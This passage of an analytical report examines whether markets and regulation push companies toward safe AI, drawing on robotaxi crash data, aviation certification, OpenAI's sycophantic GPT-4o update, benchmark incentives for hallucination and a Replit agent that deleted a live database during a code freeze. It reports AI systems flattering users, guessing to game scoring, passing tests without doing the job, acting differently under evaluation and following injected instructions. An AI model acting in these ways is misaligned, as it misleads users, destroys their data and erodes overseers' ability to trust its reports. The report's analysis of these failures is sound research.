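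These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then works out how much they must value arriving first to make that choice. Because the model assumes racing, it is not evidence that companies really are racing. When the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the prize first closes 69 per cent of the gap. When the risk is below about 12 per cent, the assumed research share is not an equilibrium, however much companies value the prize. The companies' final payoffs also do not depend on customers, so the model leaves out the pressure to build useful products that Garfinkel relies on.

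### What evidence there is

Depending on what they assume, economists can conclude that competing firms will provide either too little safety or more than the industry would choose for itself. To judge which result better fits the AI industry, it would help to observe what companies do about faults that their customers cannot see.

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in early 2026. They say that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. But several leading companies had voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, and in 2025 some added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out dangerous abilities. This behaviour does not fit very well with a simple model in which companies pay only for what customers notice, though fear of regulation or a damaged reputation might explain it.

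Bengio and colleagues also reported limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work over the long term and how fully companies keep their commitments. Few outsiders had checked compliance, partly because the companies' safety frameworks were recent and much of the necessary information was not public. Companies report too few incidents for researchers to judge how much the measures reduce harm.

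The economic models need other data too. Tsoy's model would require figures on how much providers and their business customers each spend on safety, and how much that spending reduces accidents. Pinter proposes measuring how much computing capacity agents divert from their work, and whether they divert less when companies change the agents' rewards or when market prices change.

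## Do safety-critical industries wait until AI is safe?

If companies cannot sell useful AI until it is aligned, the effect should be clearest in industries where a fault can kill people. Cars and aircraft are therefore a favourable test of Garfinkel's argument, which relies on buyers, and of Narayanan and Kapoor's, which relies on both buyers and the law.

Neither the driverless taxi industry nor aviation has done quite what the argument predicts. American companies put driverless taxis on public roads before anyone could show that they were safer than human drivers, and most of the evidence for the safest of these taxis came afterwards. Aviation has mostly avoided using machine learning to control aircraft.

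### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo says they had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
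|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These rates imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had three. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 that injured someone, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers.

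Waymo calculates the human rates from police records and mileage for each city, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because a federal estimate suggests that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be about 74 per cent below the human rate instead of 82. The airbag figures include no such adjustment and still show a reduction of 82 per cent, so the adjustment does not explain the result.

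The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has checked the earlier part of this record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Because companies must report even trivial bumps, the institute's researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

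Waymo did 4 per cent worse than human drivers in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of data there. Human drivers would be expected to have two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so a single crash changes the result considerably. Waymo's own count for Austin now covers 21 million miles and shows 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

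This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. However, the comparisons exclude freeways, and the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so they may do much worse elsewhere.

No federal rule required Waymo to produce such figures before it carried passengers. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but most do not disclose how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) identifies Waymo as the only major robotaxi company that volunteers its driverless mileage. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, warned in Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) that the current data collection system could not keep track of a large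 expansion.

### How many miles a proof needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much test driving a company would need to prove its self-driving cars safe before selling rides in them. They started from the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

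Even very safe cars will sometimes kill someone, so a realistic test has to allow for deaths and compare two rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate. The two numbers in the middle come from requiring 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. If driverless cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths, the answer is about 11 billion miles. If they halve the number of deaths, it falls to about 1.1 billion. Injuries are far more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement in those.

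Waymo has now driven far enough for a good comparison with human drivers on injuries, but not on deaths. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and even a perfect record over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest requirement. They also assume that the fleet doesn't change, but companies keep updating their software. Kalra and Paddock point out that checking whether an update has improved a good system takes many millions more miles.

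More than 80 per cent of Waymo's driverless miles came after the end of 2024, when the service was already carrying paying passengers in several cities. Waymo therefore started selling rides before it had statistical proof that they were safe, and gathered most of the evidence while doing so. A regulator that insisted on proof before the first paid ride would probably have kept Waymo off the road, and by Waymo's figures more people would have been hurt. Kalra and Paddock had warned that some uncertainty would remain when the public began to use driverless cars, and recommended simulations, small pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

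People still disagree about whether such a trial is acceptable. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two opposing arguments from 2025. A neurosurgeon compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well in a trial that doctors stop the trial early and give everyone the drug. A writer who has published a book on driverless cars replies that the authorities would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries. The second argument is weak if it ignores how many people human drivers would have killed in the meantime. But pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part, and they are not the taxi company's customers.

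### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safeguard for testing this unreliable system was a person behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over if the software failed but was not watching the road. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) names faulty computer vision as a contributing factor and argues that inattentive drivers in several such crashes did not realise how much the cars still needed them. Arizona stopped Uber's tests, and in 2020 Uber sold its self-driving business.

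Cruise, which General Motors controlled, came closer to success. Investors including Microsoft, Honda and SoftBank had put billions into it, and its valuation reached $30 billion, according to strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. Its cars were having visible trouble by then or soon afterwards. Mary Cummings, who advised NHTSA after writing her 2021 paper, lists several cases in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted the path of an oncoming car, which then hit it. In March 2023 another ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the rear of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the laser readings that detected the bus correctly.

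In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market.

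Tesla sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, that the owner must supervise, and also runs robotaxis. It has much less evidence than Waymo that its robotaxis are safe. In July 2026, Tesla told investors that they had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if this meant that nobody had been hurt, it would be weak evidence of safety. At the human injury rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would have about a 29 per cent chance of covering the same distance without injuring anyone.

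Tesla's unsupervised mileage then grew quickly, passing one million miles by early September according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether these included miles with a human supervisor. Ordinary drivers would have had around 30 injury crashes over that distance, so if all the miles were driverless, there are enough for a useful comparison. To make that comparison possible, Tesla would only have to publish its crashes and mileage as Waymo does.

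The company's newest taxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. The two with reported injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver.

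Far more people use the supervised system, and its safety is in dispute. Tesla says that cars using it have one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary on federal crash reports, counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which an airbag opened while a Tesla was using driver assistance. The number more than doubled in a year, and Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. But city driving rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the total, and cities are harder to drive in than highways, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software did not get worse.

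Supervision does not protect everyone, and people who never bought a Tesla are also at risk. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but the company redacted some of the information it gave the authorities.

### Did safety decide who succeeded?

Narayanan and Kapoor read this history as evidence that safer companies do better. Waymo has the best safety record and leads the United States in paid driverless rides, while Uber and Cruise left the business after serious accidents. This fits their view, but four companies are a small sample. Safety probably helped Waymo succeed, but an early start and money helped it become safe. It began as a Google project in 2009 and had driven 1.3 million test miles by the end of 2015, and its wealthy parent could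 pay for years of work without much revenue.

Passengers also probably could not have chosen the safer company, because only Waymo published enough data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise attracted billions of dollars without publishing such figures. Its decline became steep when California withdrew the company's permits after an accident that made national news. This case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief in regulation more than Garfinkel's belief that buyers will wait for a safe product.

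Tesla is the most awkward case for both. In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings reports that by 2023 AI in American cars had been linked to at least 25 deaths, and that NHTSA had told Tesla in 2022 of 758 complaints about cars braking for no apparent reason. Drivers kept buying and using the system. Many presumably find it useful and trust themselves to take over when it fails. This looks much like Garfinkel's "unhappy valley", where a product works well enough to sell but still needs supervision.

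Safety has nevertheless slowed driverless cars greatly. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software improves through a similar loop, in which better driving allows more realistic trips, which produce better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because each round could be only slightly larger than the last, or it would have endangered too many people.

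### Why aircraft do not fly on machine learning

Airliners have used autopilots for decades, but engineers wrote the rules those autopilots follow. A machine-learning system learns its rules from data, and regulators do not yet have a good way to check them. Aerospace America quotes Mykel Kochenderfer, who teaches aeronautics at Stanford, as saying there are "no well-established methodologies to validate artificial intelligence". An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell a plane, so the lack of validation methods makes a machine-learning system harder to get approved. Robotaxi companies face no federal requirement as strict as this.

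The European Union Aviation Safety Agency decides which aircraft and equipment may fly in Europe. It explains its thinking about AI in a 239-page concept paper, which mefby, a personal blog, introduces for outsiders. The agency wants pilots to understand any AI that assists them and to remain in command, and it does not yet allow systems that keep learning in flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has published a roadmap with seven principles and is waiting for the industry to develop standards. American companies have been reluctant to put machine learning into flight controls without knowing what certification would require. The law may not be the main obstacle, since CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* uses commercial aviation to show how regulators could apply the powers they already have.

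AI has spread faster in work where a mistake would not cause a plane crash. Claims Journal's *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (2026) describes tools that help controllers handle more take-offs and landings, while people remain in charge of the cockpit. Flight crews are campaigning against plans to fly with a single pilot. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) predicts that AI and related tools will rapidly change many parts of aviation.

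Will Hunt found the same order of adoption in a 2020 study based on interviews with people in the industry. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) reports that airlines were using automation for maintenance, route planning and advice to staff. Hunt saw little sign that competition would overwhelm safety, even though aviation has thin profit margins and a lot of competition. He described a gentle race to the top.

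Part of Hunt's explanation fits poorly with the idea that customers reward the safest seller. Aviation companies discourage one another from competing on safety, because any crash makes travellers nervous about flying. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, several airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. The companies share information about their mistakes for the same reason. Bauranov (2026) recommends in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* that robotaxi companies share this information too, and points to a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers can use it to report near misses confidentially and without fear of punishment.

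Boeing's 737 MAX shows that none of this guarantees safety. Its flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) stresses that Boeing had withheld information about the design from regulators. Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud, but a judge rejected the agreement and the government later dropped the case. Hunt took the crashes as evidence that the penalties for failure in aviation are severe, since Boeing lost money, contracts and its reputation. But Boeing had every reason to expect those severe penalties and still went ahead. California also accused Cruise of withholding information, and in both cases the regulator relied on the company for much of what it knew.

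Cummings draws a lesson for AI from this software, although it was not machine learning. NASA developed a scale of nine "technology readiness levels", from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). The scale does not include the word "software". Versions of the 737 had been flying for over fifty years and stood at level 9. Cummings puts the new software at level 5 or 6, and thinks people treated it too casually because the aircraft around it was so familiar. A company that adds a new language model to a trusted accounting program could easily make the same mistake.

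### Power grids, markets and armed forces

Operators of power grids, water systems and factories have received advice much like aviation's. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies told operators to consider whether AI was the right tool at all, keep people responsible for safety, and make sure equipment could fail safely if the AI went wrong. The principles are guidance, so they do not require a model to pass an alignment test before an operator connects it to equipment.

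Financial markets are an older example of limiting a system instead of perfecting it. Automated trading probably played a part in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers work even if no one has found the fault in a trading program, but regulators added these new curbs only after the crash.

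According to Gupta, Hunt's early findings were that makers of military aircraft electronics were even slower to automate than civilian ones. An air force has a strong reason to be cautious about the software in its planes, because unreliable software may kill its own pilots. But when software helps to choose targets, the people most likely to die from its mistakes are neither its buyers nor their employees. A commander may also gain more from a fast system than from a careful one. Hunt's findings about aircraft are therefore weak evidence of how armed forces will use AI elsewhere.

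### What carries over to general models

Waymo's record is persuasive because driving is easy to measure. The mile is a standard unit, human drivers provide a comparison, and it is clear whether an airbag opened. A general model has no equivalent of the mile because its tasks vary widely, from writing a contract to reconciling a bank account. If it hides a discrepancy in the account, there may be no police report. Success in one job can also be a poor guide to the next. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but Cummings describes its extension to cancer diagnosis as a costly failure that could have killed people.

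A robotaxi company can also limit its cars to streets it knows well. General models sell largely because they work in almost any setting, so a similar restriction would remove much of what customers pay for. Developers can more easily restrict what a particular agent is allowed to do, much as an airline lets AI plan a route but not fly the plane, but this controls the agent without aligning it.

Most of the progress in these industries has been in reliability. Nobody had to ask whether a driverless taxi was trying to do what its passengers wanted. An inspector's presence doesn't change how the car drives, so its ordinary trips are a fair sample of its behaviour. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each, so 271 million successful tasks could tell us much less about the model than 271 million miles tell us about a taxi.

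Language models share some of the problems of driving software. Cummings reports that researchers made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign by putting four small stickers on it. Prompt injection exploits language models in a similar way. Cummings also argues that driving software goes out of date as roads and vehicles change, and she expects the same of language models. She advises treating maintenance as seriously as the original development.

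Even switching a system off safely takes planning. Driverless cars stop when they meet a situation they can't handle, which is usually sensible but can cause other problems. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings describes a case in which about 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their control centre and caused a huge traffic jam. Stopped cars elsewhere have blocked emergency vehicles. Similarly, a company that relied on AI agents to pay its staff and suppliers would need another way to pay them if it suddenly had to shut all the agents down.

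The habit of reporting near misses should transfer more easily. An AI company could publish how many times its agents tried to get around a restriction and how many tasks they carried out, so that outsiders could calculate a rate, as they can for Waymo. But aviation took a long time to benefit from this kind of openness. Bauranov gives about 10 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the 1930s and 0.1 in the 1970s. Airlines could learn that slowly because the rest of the industry survived each crash and could study it, and because the next aircraft was usually not much more dangerous than the last.

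## Do consumers reward aligned chatbots?

Users can change how a chatbot answers, because developers train models towards the answers that users rate highly. If users prefer honest answers, aligning the chatbot takes little extra work, but if they prefer flattery, the same training can make it less honest while its ratings improve.

Many users probably want both good judgment and praise from a chatbot. Someone who asks whether to resign from a job wants good judgment, but may also enjoy hearing that resigning would be brave. If they give the answer a thumbs-up, the developer can't tell from the rating which of the two they liked.

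### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

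Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those for the old one. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later said was "the wrong call".

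OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

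Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Engineers had produced many candidates for an update to ChatGPT, and the one that did best in the A/B test was called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

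The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, user data outweighed it. A test for sycophancy would not have been hard to find, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

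The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming. Public ridicule got the worst version removed within days, but hundreds of millions of people went on using a version that was still sycophantic, though less so.

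### Users who wanted the warmth back

For some users the fault was serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. After the parents of a Californian teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

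ChatGPT then began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI started searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. Parents could receive an alert if a child seemed to be planning self-harm, and OpenAI said it would introduce age checks and a more restrictive model for teenagers. It had also replaced the default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. GPT-5 came out the same month the teenager's parents sued, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted its design. Legal pressure more plausibly influenced the later changes, though OpenAI's safety staff had been working on the problem since at least June.

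OpenAI would not have seen the scale of the problem in ordinary product data. When it analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people. Another 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million people, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Even if all of these users had a terrible experience, they are too small a share to change the average rating much. Some of the attached users might raise it.

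Other customers objected to the safer model, GPT-5, because they found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar division in online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9 per cent of the discussions contained serious concerns about sycophancy, such as ChatGPT's failure to challenge bad decisions, while other users valued it as emotional support.

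In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Customers could choose among several personalities. The same month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

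OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who returns with another spreadsheet probably did find it useful, but people also return to things they depend on. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the study does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does show that daily use is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for its users.

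### Experiments on flattery

Several experiments have since tested whether users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 leading models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate.

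Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering version were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, the flattering replies reduced this willingness by 21 and 28 per cent.

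Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot more, and some described it as objective. In the live conversations, they were also 13 per cent more likely to want to use it again. When participants believed that a reply came from AI instead of a person, they trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion suggests, because participants saw either an endorsement or a rebuke, and some may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery. Giving a good rating in an experiment is also different from paying for a subscription.

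*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the first of these problems by adding a neutral chatbot. In one of its studies, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, against a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so many seem to have chosen it for its company.

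The attraction also lasted over the three weeks that Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people, most of whom had regular conversations with one of the three versions. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. This is discouraging for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, at least if OpenAI measures it over only a few weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

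The harm was smaller than the earlier experiments might suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect on users' intellectual humility or the time they spent with other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral conversation did. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the critical chatbot, which prompted people to reconsider.

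Users do punish some kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, and those who found it excited tended to trust it more. Trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically people thought the chatbot agreed with them. A developer that trained for trust might therefore remove the obsequiousness and leave the uncritical agreement. Akash expected something like this when he argued that companies would fix the appearance of a fault.

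### Why models guess

Users are even less likely to notice a false answer that sounds right. A chatbot that invents a date instead of answering "I don't know" is not doing what the user wants. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), a paper mainly by OpenAI researchers, argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages models to make up answers.

Some false answers begin in pretraining, because many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to invent answers to at least a fifth of questions about birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are

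guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

When a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, a model does better on average by guessing, even if its chance of being right is 1 in 365, as with a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model about the penalty in advance. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

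OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter explanation for the public, shows how the choice of score can reverse a ranking. On one set of factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and only 26 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

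A company that advertises its models' accuracy therefore has a reason to let them keep guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, including the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

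Buyers can now compare how often models hallucinate. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark in November 2025 that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Around that time, the rate was 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 51 per cent for GPT-5.1. In the company's latest results, two versions of Gemini 4 have rates of 4 per cent. The benchmark has changed since 2025, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a fall this large probably reflects real progress.

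Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model in the latest results, with 79 per cent of its answers right, while the Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates. A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing most questions, so a low rate alone does not make it useful. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Sycophancy has been more persistent. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026. Each model received the same 60 opening messages, each asking for help with a decision and mentioning which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024, despite the GPT-4o episode and the tests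 OpenAI introduced afterwards.

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investments and sharing money. Some had no chatbot, some used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 in roughly its normal form, and some used a version instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic versions slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be due to chance, but they show no sign of demand for more flattery. Participants clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o.

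This is consistent with the finding of Ibrahim and colleagues, because the two studies changed chatbots in opposite directions. Users missed the validating language that Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately removed to make their neutral chatbot, but did not want the flattery that Conlon and Schwardmann added to a normal one. Today's models may already flatter users about as much as most people like. If so, competition limits how sycophantic chatbots become, which explains why OpenAI had to withdraw HH, but it also gives companies little reason to make them much less sycophantic. The optimists were right about how quickly the fault would be corrected in 2025, but the sceptics were right that the pressure that caused it would remain.

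The remaining sycophancy seems to do less damage to everyday decisions than many researchers feared. The normal chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although 82 per cent of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also made people's answers slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People seem to take some flattery into account and still learn from the advice.

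That result does not extend to someone losing touch with reality over weeks of conversation. The comparison of 102 models covers only the first reply to each message, and the experiment used short chats about set problems. The worst cases in 2025 developed over many hours of use. The psychiatrists who found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o also found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

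## Are failures fixed in the agents that businesses buy?

Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot may never complain about it, but a business that loses data or money through an AI agent has a strong reason to. It can ask for a refund, warn other customers or buy from someone else. If paying customers can get misalignment fixed in any product, they should be able to get it fixed in the agents that businesses buy.

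But customers can only complain about failures they notice. A company finds out about a deleted database almost at once. It may not find out that its agent follows strangers' instructions until a stranger gives it one, and it may never learn that a program its agent wrote passes the tests without doing the job. If customer complaints drive the fixes, destructive accidents should have declined fastest and cheating slowest.

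### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building a web app with Replit's AI coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held his contacts with executives. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025). Replit recovered the data, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog.

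Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. NDTV reports that over the same weekend the company began separating development databases, where an agent can experiment, from the production databases that a business relies on. Replit was also working on a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without it changing their code.

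Market discipline rarely works faster than this. Lemkin's public complaint probably helped, and a customer with no audience might have waited longer. But the main repair, separating the databases, changed what the agent could reach without changing how it behaves. An agent that deletes a database against instructions might also delete a mailbox, and separating the databases would not prevent that. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this control and would probably be satisfied with it, but Garfinkel's argument holds only if agents become less likely to act against instructions in the first place.

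### Have agents become less destructive?

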